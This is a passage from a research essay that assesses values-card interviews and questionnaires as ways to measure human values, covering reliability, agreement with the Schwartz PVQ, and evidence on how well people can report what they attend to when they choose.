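Klingefjord and colleagues also take from Taylor the idea of an "epistemic gain", a move from one value to another that corrects an error or omission in the first. The Christian participant described a change that could count as one. She told the chatbot that when she thought she was pregnant at college, she would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. She said she has since matured in her faith and no longer considers herself pro-choice. An interview at college would have produced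 a very different card, but the difference would come from a change in her values, not a fault in the interview.

The reply is right about changes over years, and it may be right about some changes over an hour. But Taylor did not think all formulations are equally good. People can deceive themselves about what they care about, and a mistaken account can still shape them. If any new answer counts as growth, no result could count against the interview. Learning should also last beyond the next task, and the shift in the compass experiment did not.

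The reply also doesn't show that a card accurately records the past. Suppose the interview helps the manager realise that she wants to be understood correctly, and from then on she watches for phrasings that her staff could misread. The card has become true, and she may be better off for it, but it would give a researcher the wrong answer about what had guided her feedback before the interview.

A third interview would help to separate lasting change from error. If a person's value stays the same and the interview is merely inconsistent, her first card should resemble the third as closely as it resembles the second. If she is really changing, the first and third cards should be further apart. David Heise, an American sociologist, used this difference in 1969 to estimate reliability from three measurements. Suppose a researcher turns each card into scores, for instance by rating how strongly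 it expresses various policies, and correlates the scores across people:

| | Interviews 1 and 2 | Interviews 2 and 3 | Interviews 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error only (reliability .5) | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Lasting change only (true values correlate at .8 from one interview to the next) | .80 | .80 | .64 |
| Both | .40 | .40 | .32 |

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, which in the last row is .40 × .40 / .32 = .50. The method assumes that the interview is equally reliable each time and that later changes don't depend on earlier ones. The kidney data contain a faint sign of lasting change. Keswani and colleagues found that the models of a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the rank correlation was only −.12, and growing fatigue could produce the same trend.

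Lasting change could still come from the chatbot's influence instead of learning. The direction of the changes can also help show whether they are errors. In the trial, participants agreed that someone who moved from a card about inspiring discipline in a child to one about igniting curiosity had become wiser. Suppose 40 parents switch between these two cards from one interview to the next. If the switches are errors, about 20 parents should go each way, because errors are equally likely in both interviews. If 32 moved towards curiosity and 8 towards discipline, error would be a very poor explanation, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

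A model that favours curiosity would also produce that split, so the study would need a second group that has its first interview on the day the others have their second. If the newcomers favour curiosity just as often, the first interview did not cause the change. Participants could then look at their two cards, without dates, and explain what one of them misses. Those who have learned something should be able to say what was wrong with their earlier card. The most convincing evidence would be that the parents' new decisions about their children followed the later card better than the earlier one, and still did a month later.

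### How inconsistency limits prediction

Until someone does this, nobody knows how reliable a values interview is, and its reliability limits how well it can predict behaviour. As with the questionnaires, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose scores based on the card have a reliability of .5 and the measure of later choices has one of .8. Even if the value and the choices were perfectly related, the expected correlation would be √(.5 × .8), or about .63, and the card would explain at most 40% of the variance in the measured choices. An observed correlation of .30 would imply a true correlation of about .47.

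Repeating the interview and averaging the scores raises the highest expected correlation. If one interview has a reliability of .5, the average of two has a reliability of .67, and the highest expected correlation rises to .73. With four interviews, both figures are .80.

This limit holds only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a researcher interviews people and has them make the choices in the same sitting, a passing shift caused by the chatbot can affect both. The card would then appear to predict behaviour better than it does, and the correlation could exceed the limit. The choices should come days later, after a shift like the one in the compass experiment has had time to fade.

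A person's own consistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their single choices. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a forecaster who always named the patient that someone usually picks would have been wrong on 12% to 14% of the hard kidney decisions. Keswani and colleagues' models had a higher error rate for the unsteady group than for the steady group, by 16 percentage points when each person had their own model. Researchers who test a card's predictions should therefore present some of the choices twice. A card that correctly predicts 80% of a person's hard choices is nearly as good as possible if they repeat their own answers 80% of the time, but it leaves a lot unexplained if they repeat them 99% of the time.

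## Do questionnaire scores match the values people express in situations?

A values interview could give the same result every time and still describe the wrong thing. One check is whether it agrees with a different measure of the same values (convergent validity), and Schwartz's well-tested questionnaires are the obvious comparison. Nobody seems to have published a study that gave the same people both a questionnaire and a values-card interview, but several researchers have compared people's questionnaire scores with the values they express in particular situations.

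The results are hard to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues think that values depend heavily on context, so they would expect a questionnaire about general values to miss much of what a card records. Very close agreement between the two would suggest that a card collects the same information more slowly. But weak agreement alone doesn't show whether a card records values that the questionnaire misses or nothing real about the person, because either could produce it.

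### Ranking values for one question

In the largest comparison, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build a dataset called Re³Culture. Each participant filled in the 21-item PVQ. Then, over several rounds, they chose a topic, such as family or work, and a question about it that they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they picked the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing, ranked them by importance and wrote an answer guided by the ranking.

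Yao and colleagues had a language model translate the chosen values into Schwartz's ten. For each question, they took every pair of values that a participant had ranked differently and checked whether her questionnaire scores put the pair in the same order. For example, when a participant ranked conformity above self-direction for a question about obeying an unfair law, the prediction was correct if her conformity score was also higher. Tied scores counted as no prediction. Overall, the questionnaire scores predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

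A participant's own scores did better than the scores of people with quite different profiles, so the questionnaire does contain some information about what people put first in a situation. A standard formula shows how little. If the differences between scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in the right order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the gap separating two values on the questionnaire and the gap separating them in the situation. A share of .53 corresponds to a correlation of only about .09.

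The translation step is a weak point. If a participant picks "supporting one's parents" as her top value, a language model could reasonably file it under tradition, conformity or benevolence, which the questionnaire scores separately. Every wrong choice pushes the result towards 50%.

Priorities also differed between topics. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had more weight on average than self-direction (.201 against .153). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction had more weight (.361 against .115). If individuals reverse their priorities in the same way, even a perfect questionnaire that gives each person one set of scores would rank the two values wrongly for one of the topics. But these are group averages, and participants chose their own questions. The averages could look the same if cautious people mostly picked legal questions and independent-minded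 people mostly picked questions about their own lives.

Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people directly for their priorities in a situation. They used a language model to test whether the stated priorities fitted what participants wrote. The model compared each answer with the participant's ranking and, as a control, with the same ranking with the top two values swapped.

| Model's judgement of the written answer | Participant's own ranking | Top two values swapped |
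|---|---|---|
| Fits the values and clearly follows their order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Fits the values, but the order is unclear | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Conflicts with the ranking | 4.7% | 15.5% |

The first two rows add up to a fit of 95.3% for the real ranking and 84.5% for the swapped one. Most of the 95.3% would therefore have been there even if participants had ranked their top two values in the wrong order. The order does carry some information, since swapping the values tripled the rate of conflict.

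The judgements also seem inconsistent. An answer that clearly puts accuracy before social order should conflict with a ranking that puts social order first. So about 35% of the answers should have conflicted with the swapped ranking, but the model judged that fewer than half that many did. The model's judgement of an answer seems to have depended partly on the ranking it had just seen.

This would not be strong evidence about what guides people even if the judge were perfect. Participants ranked the values before writing their answers and were told to follow the ranking, so a good fit mainly shows that they followed instructions.

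### Choosing between prepared actions

People can also reveal priorities by choosing what to do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. In one scenario, a separated parent learns that the father is taking their three-year-old son to his new partner's house, which will have a bouncy castle. The parents had agreed to discuss introductions to new partners first. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, to propose a meeting about the agreement, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or to remind the father of the family's traditions.

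Fifty-five Americans completed the 40-item PVQ and then answered 110 of these scenarios, plus five repeats and five attention checks. The researchers kept the 47 people who passed at least three of the checks. They report a correlation of .41 between questionnaire scores and scenario choices, and call the mismatch a "knowledge-action gap".

The correlation of .41 seems to be between the 47 people's average rating of each value and how often the group chose actions that expressed it. That gives only ten pairs of numbers, too few to distinguish the correlation from zero. It also doesn't show whether people who scored high on security were more likely to choose the cautious actions. The group correlation could be .41 whether individual scores predicted individual choices very well or not at all.

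More surprisingly, the group's average choices correlated at .99 with those of ten language models. People and models may both have been reacting to how sensible each option sounded. In the bouncy castle scenario, someone who cares a great deal about tradition might still prefer a meeting to a lecture on family customs, because a meeting is an obviously reasonable suggestion. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Of those reasons, 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 11.4% mentioned agreement with the person's values. If people choose between prepared actions in a similar way, their choices would be poor evidence of their values.

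People can make the same choice because of different values, an old objection to the Allport-Vernon inventory that also applies here. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore was concerned with accuracy, and the one from China was concerned with public safety and social order.

### Values inferred from a month of chat

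Yun and colleagues studied people's everyday chats instead of presenting them with situations. Their 20 participants chatted with Day about whatever was happening in their lives, sending about 160 messages each, and filled in the 57-item PVQ-RR. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items as if it were that person. The researchers recruited the participants through their own networks. All were in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and many were students. The researchers therefore treat their numbers as descriptive and don't generalise from them.

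Across the values, the model's scores correlated with the participants' own at about .58. The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. Random picks from six options would match about 17% of answers exactly, so the model clearly did better than chance. The 63.6% is less informative, because always answering 5 would come within one point of every answer of 4, 5 or 6, and people tend to say that most of the portraits are like them. The correlation may also be inflated, since most people rank the values in a similar order.

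Agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. Yun and colleagues report a weighted kappa for each of 19 values, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The kappas range from .01 to .48, with a median of .26. The lowest was for forming one's own ideas, although the model's answer was within a point of the participant's on 74.6% of those items. Probably nearly everyone rated that value highly, and the model's predictions did not distinguish who rated it higher.

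Many of the model's errors came from treating topics a participant hadn't mentioned as unimportant to him. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have been right, and an attention-based description should leave out a value that he endorses but never thinks about. Or he may have been swayed by a fluent explanation, as Yun and colleagues think. Another participant rated being wealthy 5, and the model gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

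### The blind comparisons and the false personas

Participants also saw two charts of their values, one from their questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire chart represented them better. That is some evidence for the questionnaire, but they may have recognised their own answers. One participant preferred the model's chart because they had misread some of the questions, and another because they thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale.

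In a separate test, language models answered five questions on each participant's behalf. One was about wealth, another was about community versus individual freedom, and the participant had written the other three to ask a potential friend. The models wrote one version of each answer from the participant's chats, one from the questionnaire scores alone, one from random scores, and one under instructions to express the opposite of the participant's views. Participants rated the unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

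| Source of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Deliberate opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

These false personas provide a comparison that the values-card trial lacked. The gap of 2.56 points between the chat-based and opposite answers to personal questions is large, but people can easily reject an answer designed to contradict them. The random scores are a harder test, and against them the gap is only 1.13 points. Some participants gave the random answers middling marks because they sounded pleasant and general, as Forer's students might have done. An answer based on another participant's chats would have been an even better comparison.

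The questionnaire-based answers were rated close to the chat-based ones, and slightly higher on wealth. This counts against the idea that a questionnaire misses nearly everything that matters in context, because a model needed only 19 numbers to write answers that people recognised. The chat-based version also had an advantage unrelated to values, since it could imitate how a participant talks and the ratings did not separate style from opinion. But the questions about wealth and community asked for general views, which a questionnaire about general values should capture best. Several of the participants' own questions were about everyday tastes, such as hobbies, so good answers to them are weak evidence of how someone would make a difficult choice.

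### The same people in different settings

If context changes what people value, the same person should give different answers in different settings. Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* with eight users of health apps, recruited from their own contacts. Each person sorted ten statements from the PVQ from least to most important, then did the same with ten complaints based on reviews of health apps, one for each of Schwartz's values. In the complaint about security, an app listed defibrillators that the public couldn't use.

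The researchers used Q-methodology, which groups people whose sortings are similar. The general statements produced three groups and the complaints produced two. Only concern for security and for success appeared in both sets of groups. Obie and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, take this as a sign that people's priorities change with the setting.

The difference could have come from the statements instead. People who rank PVQ portraits are describing themselves, but people who rank complaints are judging how bad an app is. The statement for pleasure was about having a good time in the first sorting and about fear of pain in the second, so someone could rank the two differently without caring any more or less about pleasure. Nobody sorted either set twice, so it is also unknown how much the groups would have changed if people had sorted the same statements again.

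Koo and colleagues provide better evidence that variation between settings is real. Their 18 participants supplied 79 logs of their own chats, each with a different person or group, and a language model scored every conversation for Schwartz's ten values. The researchers then held back some conversations and tried to identify the person or group in each from the value scores alone. Their odds of being right were twice those of chance, which for a participant with four chat partners would mean a correct answer about 40% of the time instead of 25%.

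Random errors could not produce this result, because errors in one conversation would not recur in others with the same person. Before seeing any scores, participants also wrote down how they thought their values differed between relationships, and their accounts matched the scores more often than chance. Part of the pattern may still come from what people talk about. Someone who talks to her adviser mostly about work will show more concern for achievement in those conversations, even if she cares about it equally everywhere.

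### Two explanations for weak agreement

One explanation for these results is that questionnaires miss what matters in context. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used PVQ-21 scores to tailor AI advice on everyday dilemmas for 121 people, but declined to treat the scores as predictions of what people would choose, because the same value can motivate different actions. A parent who cares most about family might turn down a promotion to be at home more, or accept it to pay for the children's education. Participants chose which of three AI advisors to ask. The most popular, with 40% of the choices, used the participant's higher-scoring value to argue for the option the researchers had assigned to the lower-scoring one. People may like to hear the other side, but one would also expect this result if scores are a poor guide to which option someone favours.

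The other explanation is that the situational measures are noisy. In Huang and colleagues' study, each person had about 43 chances to choose each value. Someone who would choose a value a quarter of the time in the long run could easily choose it in anywhere from 12% to 38% of those chances. The rankings in Re³Culture are also subject to error from a participant's judgement about a single question and from a language model's translation.

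Noise probably doesn't fully explain the 53%. Suppose the gaps between questionnaire scores and the gaps between situational priorities each have a reliability of .4. Two measures of exactly the same thing would then correlate at .40, and the questionnaire would predict about 63% of pairs correctly. For noise alone to lower that to 53%, the gaps between situational priorities would need a reliability of about .02. So unless the rankings are almost entirely noise, general values probably have only a small influence on how people rank values for a particular question.

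The rankings depend partly on the question itself, since most people will put safety high when the subject is a missing defibrillator. Comparing people who answered the same question removes this influence. The remaining differences can come from their general priorities, from a lasting way of handling that kind of choice, or from error. A questionnaire can detect only the first of these, and a values card is meant to capture the second.

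Suppose that general priorities account for 10% of the differences between people. Two very different situations are then possible:

| | Context matters | Mostly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Differences due to general priorities | 10% | 10% |
| Differences due to a lasting way of handling this kind of choice | 40% | 0% |
| Differences due to error | 50% | 90% |
| Highest expected correlation with a perfect questionnaire | .32 | .32 |
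| Correlation between two situational measurements of the same people | .50 | .10 |

Both columns show the same correlation with the questionnaire, so a study that measures each person once in each way cannot distinguish the two columns, however many people it includes.

### Evidence that would separate them

The last row of the table points to the simplest test, repeating the situational measure. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale, and people gave the same answer to a repeated scenario 69.4% of the time. Random picks from four options would match 25% of the time, so kappa is about .59 and the choices were not mostly noise. But participants saw both versions within a session of about two hours and may have remembered their first answer. As with repeated values cards, to show stable individual differences, the 69.4% would also have to be clearly higher than the agreement between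 different people on the same scenario.

Huang and colleagues have made their raw results public, so other researchers could check this. They could also calculate a correlation missing from the published figure, between each person's security score and how often that person chose the cautious action. If the correlation rose as they included more scenarios per person, noise was hiding part of the connection. If it levelled off at a low value while people's choices stayed consistent between the two halves of the scenarios, the questionnaire was missing a stable tendency in those choices.

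Re³Culture could support a similar test, because its participants answered questions in several rounds. Researchers could check whether a participant's ranking for one family question predicts her ranking for the next better than her questionnaire scores or the ranking of a stranger from the same culture. Yao and colleagues report that rankings are most alike when they come from the same culture and topic, which is encouraging. But participants picked their values from a list made for each question, and questions on the same topic probably had similar lists, which alone would make the rankings more alike.

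For values cards, a researcher could add the questionnaire to a retest that compares each person's two cards with each other and with a stranger's card for the same choice. Participants could translate their own cards into Schwartz's values, so that the study would not rely on a language model's guess. If a person's two cards were much more like each other than like the stranger's, and her questionnaire scores did not explain the similarity, the cards would be recording something about her that the questionnaire misses. Otherwise, the card's disagreement with the questionnaire would not count in the card's favour.

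## Can people report accurately what they attend to when they choose?

Questionnaires and values-card interviews both rely on what people say about themselves, but a card requires a harder kind of self-knowledge. A woman may know that she values security without knowing what she paid attention to when she chose her flat. If she gets that wrong, her card will be wrong even if she sincerely endorses it.

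### Reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case against such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

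Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by looking inward. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

If this is right, outsiders should explain a person's judgements as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application for a counselling post. The researchers varied five details, including the applicant's academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such details would affect people.

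For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses at .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The experiment was a harsh test because each woman read only one version of the application. To report correctly, she had to know how she would have rated the same applicant if it had not mentioned the coffee. Each correlation also compares group averages for only five details, so it is weak evidence about whether any individual knew her own reasons.

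The outsider's guess is still a useful standard for judging values cards. A card lists plausible and admirable reasons, the kind a person would produce by asking herself why good people make such choices. A stranger who knew only the question and a few facts about the participant might write a similar card. The participant's own card should describe her attention more accurately than the stranger's.

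### What people can remember attending to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that accuracy depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report information while they are attending to it, and can often recall it soon afterwards. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. On this account, the shoppers may never have thought about position and so had no memory of it to report.

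Having people think aloud during a task is the least demanding method, and asking about one occasion immediately afterwards is the next best. After many trials, people asked a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" have to select and summarise memories, and people asked for their reasons may have no remembered answer. Ericsson and Simon also distinguish between agreeing with a description and supplying details. Someone who says yes when asked whether she solved a problem in stages may be guessing, but if she names the stages in an order that fits her other behaviour, she probably remembers them.

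By these standards, the values interview usually opens with a weak question, because it asks what the participant generally attends to in similar choices. Asking for a story is better because it concerns a single occasion, but the story may be years old, and Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time. An interviewer could get better evidence from the manager with the Honest Exchange card by calling her just after a meeting and asking what she had noticed in the last five minutes.

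Nisbett and Wilson's findings and Ericsson and Simon's reply are largely compatible, because what people attend to can differ from what influences their choice. A shopper could examine the weave of every pair of stockings and still choose the last pair because it was last. A card listing weave as what she attends to would be accurate but would not predict which pair she picked.

### Checking a report against choices

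Researchers can check what people say matters to them by giving them many choices between options whose features the researchers control. The usual model gives each option a total value:

$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + \dots$$

Each *x* is an option's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight the person puts on that attribute. In this approach, called policy capturing or judgment analysis, the researcher estimates the weights from the choices and compares them with the weights the person states.

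Suppose a woman is choosing a care home for her father. The staff are either warm (1) or merely polite (0), the home is ten minutes away (1) or forty (0), and it has the lower price (1) or the higher one (0). She chooses between 150 pairs of invented homes, and each pair differs in only one of the three attributes. A common assumption is that she picks home A over home B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_A-U_B)}}$$

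When two homes differ in only one attribute, that attribute's weight is the difference between their values. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the times a participant chooses the better home to the times she does not. Afterwards, she divides 100 points among the attributes according to how much each one mattered.

| Attribute | Chose the better home | Fitted weight | Share of fitted weights | Points she gives it |
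|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm staff | 31 of 50 | 0.5 | 14% | 50 |
| Close to her house | 44 of 50 | 2.0 | 57% | 30 |
| Lower price | 37 of 50 | 1.0 | 29% | 20 |

The correlation between her points and the fitted weights is −.50, and the two can predict different choices. If she chooses between two equally expensive homes, one forty minutes away with warm staff and one ten minutes away with polite staff, her points favour the first. The fitted weights give the first home a value of 0.5 and the second a value of 2.0, so the model predicts that she will choose the second 82% of the time. In real studies, several attributes vary at once and software estimates all the weights together, but the comparison between points and weights is the same.

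The mismatch doesn't prove that she is deceiving herself. A fitted weight applies to the difference between the levels she saw. If the researcher had replaced "polite" with "rough", warmth would probably have had a much larger weight. She may have been thinking of rough staff when she gave warmth 50 points. Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the statistical model and the person's description are both attempts to recover a policy, and either can fail. For a fair comparison, the researcher would need to ask her how much the difference between warm and polite staff mattered in these choices.

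A fitted weight does not measure attention. Someone choosing a home might study every price but decide each time that the difference was too small to matter, and price would then get a low weight. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) similarly note that hundreds of studies have produced useful models of people's judgements that need not mirror the mental steps involved.

### How well stated and fitted weights agree

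In early studies, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, and stockbrokers judged companies from figures such as earnings ratios. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights in every study that allowed a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that nearly all the studies showed some agreement, which they had found almost nowhere else. They suggested that the professionals were remembering rules from their training and could have stated accurate weights before they made any judgements.

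The weighted sum can also be the wrong model. For some people, warm staff might matter only if the home is close enough for regular visits, and three separate weights can't express that. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* reports that regression models reproduced people's judgements more accurately than their stated weights did. But when people described policies that essentially added up the attributes, the predictions from regression and from stated weights were highly correlated.

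*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) allowed for different ways of choosing. About 720 Americans each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes in a table. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute. The researchers fitted models with and without the shortcuts and found that only 40% of people had used a weighted sum of all the attributes. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people's reports look less accurate than they were.

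Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for accurately reporting how that person had made them. This is a better test than Nisbett and Bellows's because the observers had the same visible evidence as the person choosing.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
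| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Observers' average correlation | .63 | not tested | .32 |
| Named the best-fitting combination of shortcuts (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These results are much better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental study to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more.

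People were more accurate than the observers, which suggests that they were not just inferring what they had attended to from their choices. They might have relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, but they think introspection is more likely, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at describing people of a similar background to their own.

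People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. No trait the researchers measured, including how insightful people thought they were about themselves, reliably predicted accuracy. An interviewer therefore can't identify accurate reporters by asking people how well they know themselves, and a participant's confidence in her card is weak evidence that it is right.

The conditions were also easier than those of a values interview. Participants knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing, and they gave their reports just after making 100 similar choices. They were given the attributes and only had to say how much each one mattered. A participant in a values interview has to identify the attributes herself, usually for choices she made long ago. She may also want to look wise, which is unlikely to be a motive when choosing between kitchens. The correlation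 of .57 for films, where the attributes were qualities such as plot and dialogue, may be a better guide to values interviews than the .86 for homes, but it could still overstate how accurate people's reports are in those interviews.

### Attributes people say they ignored

Economists have studied a simpler kind of report, in which people say which attributes of a product they ignored when choosing. Economists use choice experiments to estimate what people would pay for attributes such as a fair-trade label, and the estimate can be wrong if some people never consider the label. This is called attribute non-attendance. Researchers can look for it by asking people, by fitting a model of their choices that allows some attributes to have zero weight, or by recording where people look.

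The simplest way to check whether people ignored an attribute, as they say they did, is to estimate a separate weight on it for them. If they did ignore it, the weight should be zero. *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments* (Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues, 2017) cites several studies in which the weight was not zero. People who say "I ignored the price" may mean that they cared about it only a little.

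Such answers also vary with the survey method. *Mode and Frame Matter* compares answers to the same kind of question from an internet panel, people interviewed in person and people who replied by mail. About 11% of the internet panel said they had ignored the cost, compared with 24% of one of the other groups. The groups may have contained different kinds of people, so the survey method is not the only possible cause.

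Recording eye movements avoids relying on what people say they attended to, but it has other problems. Van Loo and colleagues had 81 coffee buyers choose between packages that varied in price and in four sustainability labels. They counted an attribute as ignored if a person did not look at it, or in a stricter version looked at it less than twice, and then tested whether it still affected the choice. Some of the labels had no effect when they were ignored, but price affected choices even when it was counted as ignored, under every definition the researchers tried. The software counted only looks of at least 80 milliseconds and the researchers discarded the first look at each screen, so they could have missed a quick glance at a price.

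People can also look at something without attending to it. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* describes inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something their eyes rest on because they are occupied with something else. So even a complete record of a person's gaze would not show what she had noticed.

Two other experiments compared the attributes people looked at with those they said they had considered. *Visual Attention And Attribute Attendance In Multi‐Attribute Choice Experiments* reports that the two differed substantially. Both kinds of data still improved the researchers' model of people's preferences, and each added information the other lacked. *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences*, an experiment on country-of-origin labels for food, found only weak links between gaze, estimated preferences and what people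 said they had used, though people who looked at an attribute more tended to value it more.

Attention may also change from one choice to the next. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tracked the eyes of 32 staff and doctoral students at an Australian university as they chose medicines for poor sleep or joint pain. The researchers varied the number of attributes from three to eight. People left more attributes unread when there were more of them, and most did not look at a consistent share across choices. Part of that inconsistency came from the design, which kept changing the amount of information, but the amount of information also varies in real life. A card that accurately describes what someone attends to in a quiet conversation may not describe what she attends to when there are six other things to consider.

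### Values that direct attention

The experiments so far recorded people's attention or asked them about it. A stronger test of whether values direct attention is to change people's values or how much they think about them. In *Motivated Decision Making*, Verplanken and Holland (2002) brought environmental values to people's minds. This led them to pay more attention to environmental information about products, give it more weight, and make more environmentally friendly choices.

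This is good evidence for the theory behind values cards, but Verplanken and Holland found such effects only when a value was both active in people's minds and central to how they saw themselves. Someone could therefore describe a value truthfully in an interview and attend to nothing connected with it the next day, because nothing had reminded her of it. The interview also activates the value, which is another reason to wait a few days before testing a card.

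### What people leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the attributes. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can supply their own. They asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in an important decision, then showed them a master list of about 30 objectives. The students ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked any that matched one they had already written down.

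| Average number of objectives | Choosing a business school (62 students) | Choosing a business school (70 executive students) | Choosing a summer internship (28 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Students omitted more than half of the objectives they later said were relevant, including important ones. In the first study, 10% failed to list the objective they then ranked most important, and 71% omitted at least one of their top five. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves, and 35% of them had omitted their most important objective.

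Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the omissions. The students choosing internships were making that decision at the time, and they had a week and a reminder to think about their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had omitted at 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for those they had listed.

People may tick whatever sounds sensible on a list, just as they may accept a fluent values card. To check for this, Bond and colleagues added "mentoring other employees", an objective no student had mentioned, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not approving everything. The researchers also think they undercounted the objectives students had left out, because some students matched objectives very generously. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

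A student who leaves an objective off her list may have cared about it all along and forgotten to write it down, in which case a values card based on the list would be incomplete. Or she may never have thought about it while choosing, in which case an attention-based card should leave it out, even though she agrees that it matters. Bond and colleagues suspect that people often decide using whichever objectives come to mind, which supports the second explanation. Fitting weights to a student's choices would help distinguish the two explanations, since an objective that never came to mind should have little effect on what she chose.

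In a later study, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) report that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when researchers gave them the names of categories, or challenged them to do better and warned them that they had missed important ones. A values interviewer could use the same prompts, which are safer than offering finished policies to approve because the participant still has to supply the content.

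### Attention for its own sake

None of these methods can show whether someone attends to a thing for its own sake. Suppose one woman wants her father's care home to be close because a short drive saves her time, and another because she treasures their evenings together. Their choices, fitted weights and eye movements could be identical, but only the second woman's reason belongs on a values card. Bond and colleagues draw a similar line between means objectives and fundamental ones. They note that one student may want to learn more to earn a higher salary, while another may see learning as an end in itself, but they did not try to separate the two in their studies.

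Counterfactual questions, which ask what someone would do in different circumstances, could help. The researcher would remove the benefit that a feature brings and see whether the person still attends to it. The first woman could repeat her 150 choices after reading that a driver will take her to either home and that she can work on the way. If her weight on distance fell from 2.0 to about 0, distance had mattered to her only as a means. The second woman might need a different question, in which her father will move in with her in a few weeks and she will see him every evening until then, wherever he stays. Her weight on distance should also fall, since closeness was a means to time with him. The interviewer could then ask the same kind of question about time with him. If she would still want it when he no longer remembered her visits and they made no difference to his health, it probably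 belongs on her card.

People may not believe the circumstances these questions ask them to imagine, and may go on assuming that a distant home will take up more of their time. They may also say what a devoted daughter would say, and because the cases are hypothetical, they have no memory of what they attended to. Asking people to make choices instead of giving explanations reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it. Continuing to attend to something after the circumstances change is also weaker evidence than stopping. The manager might go on checking her phrasing out of habit after the legal department stops reading her emails, but if she stopped within a month, the policy was almost certainly instrumental.

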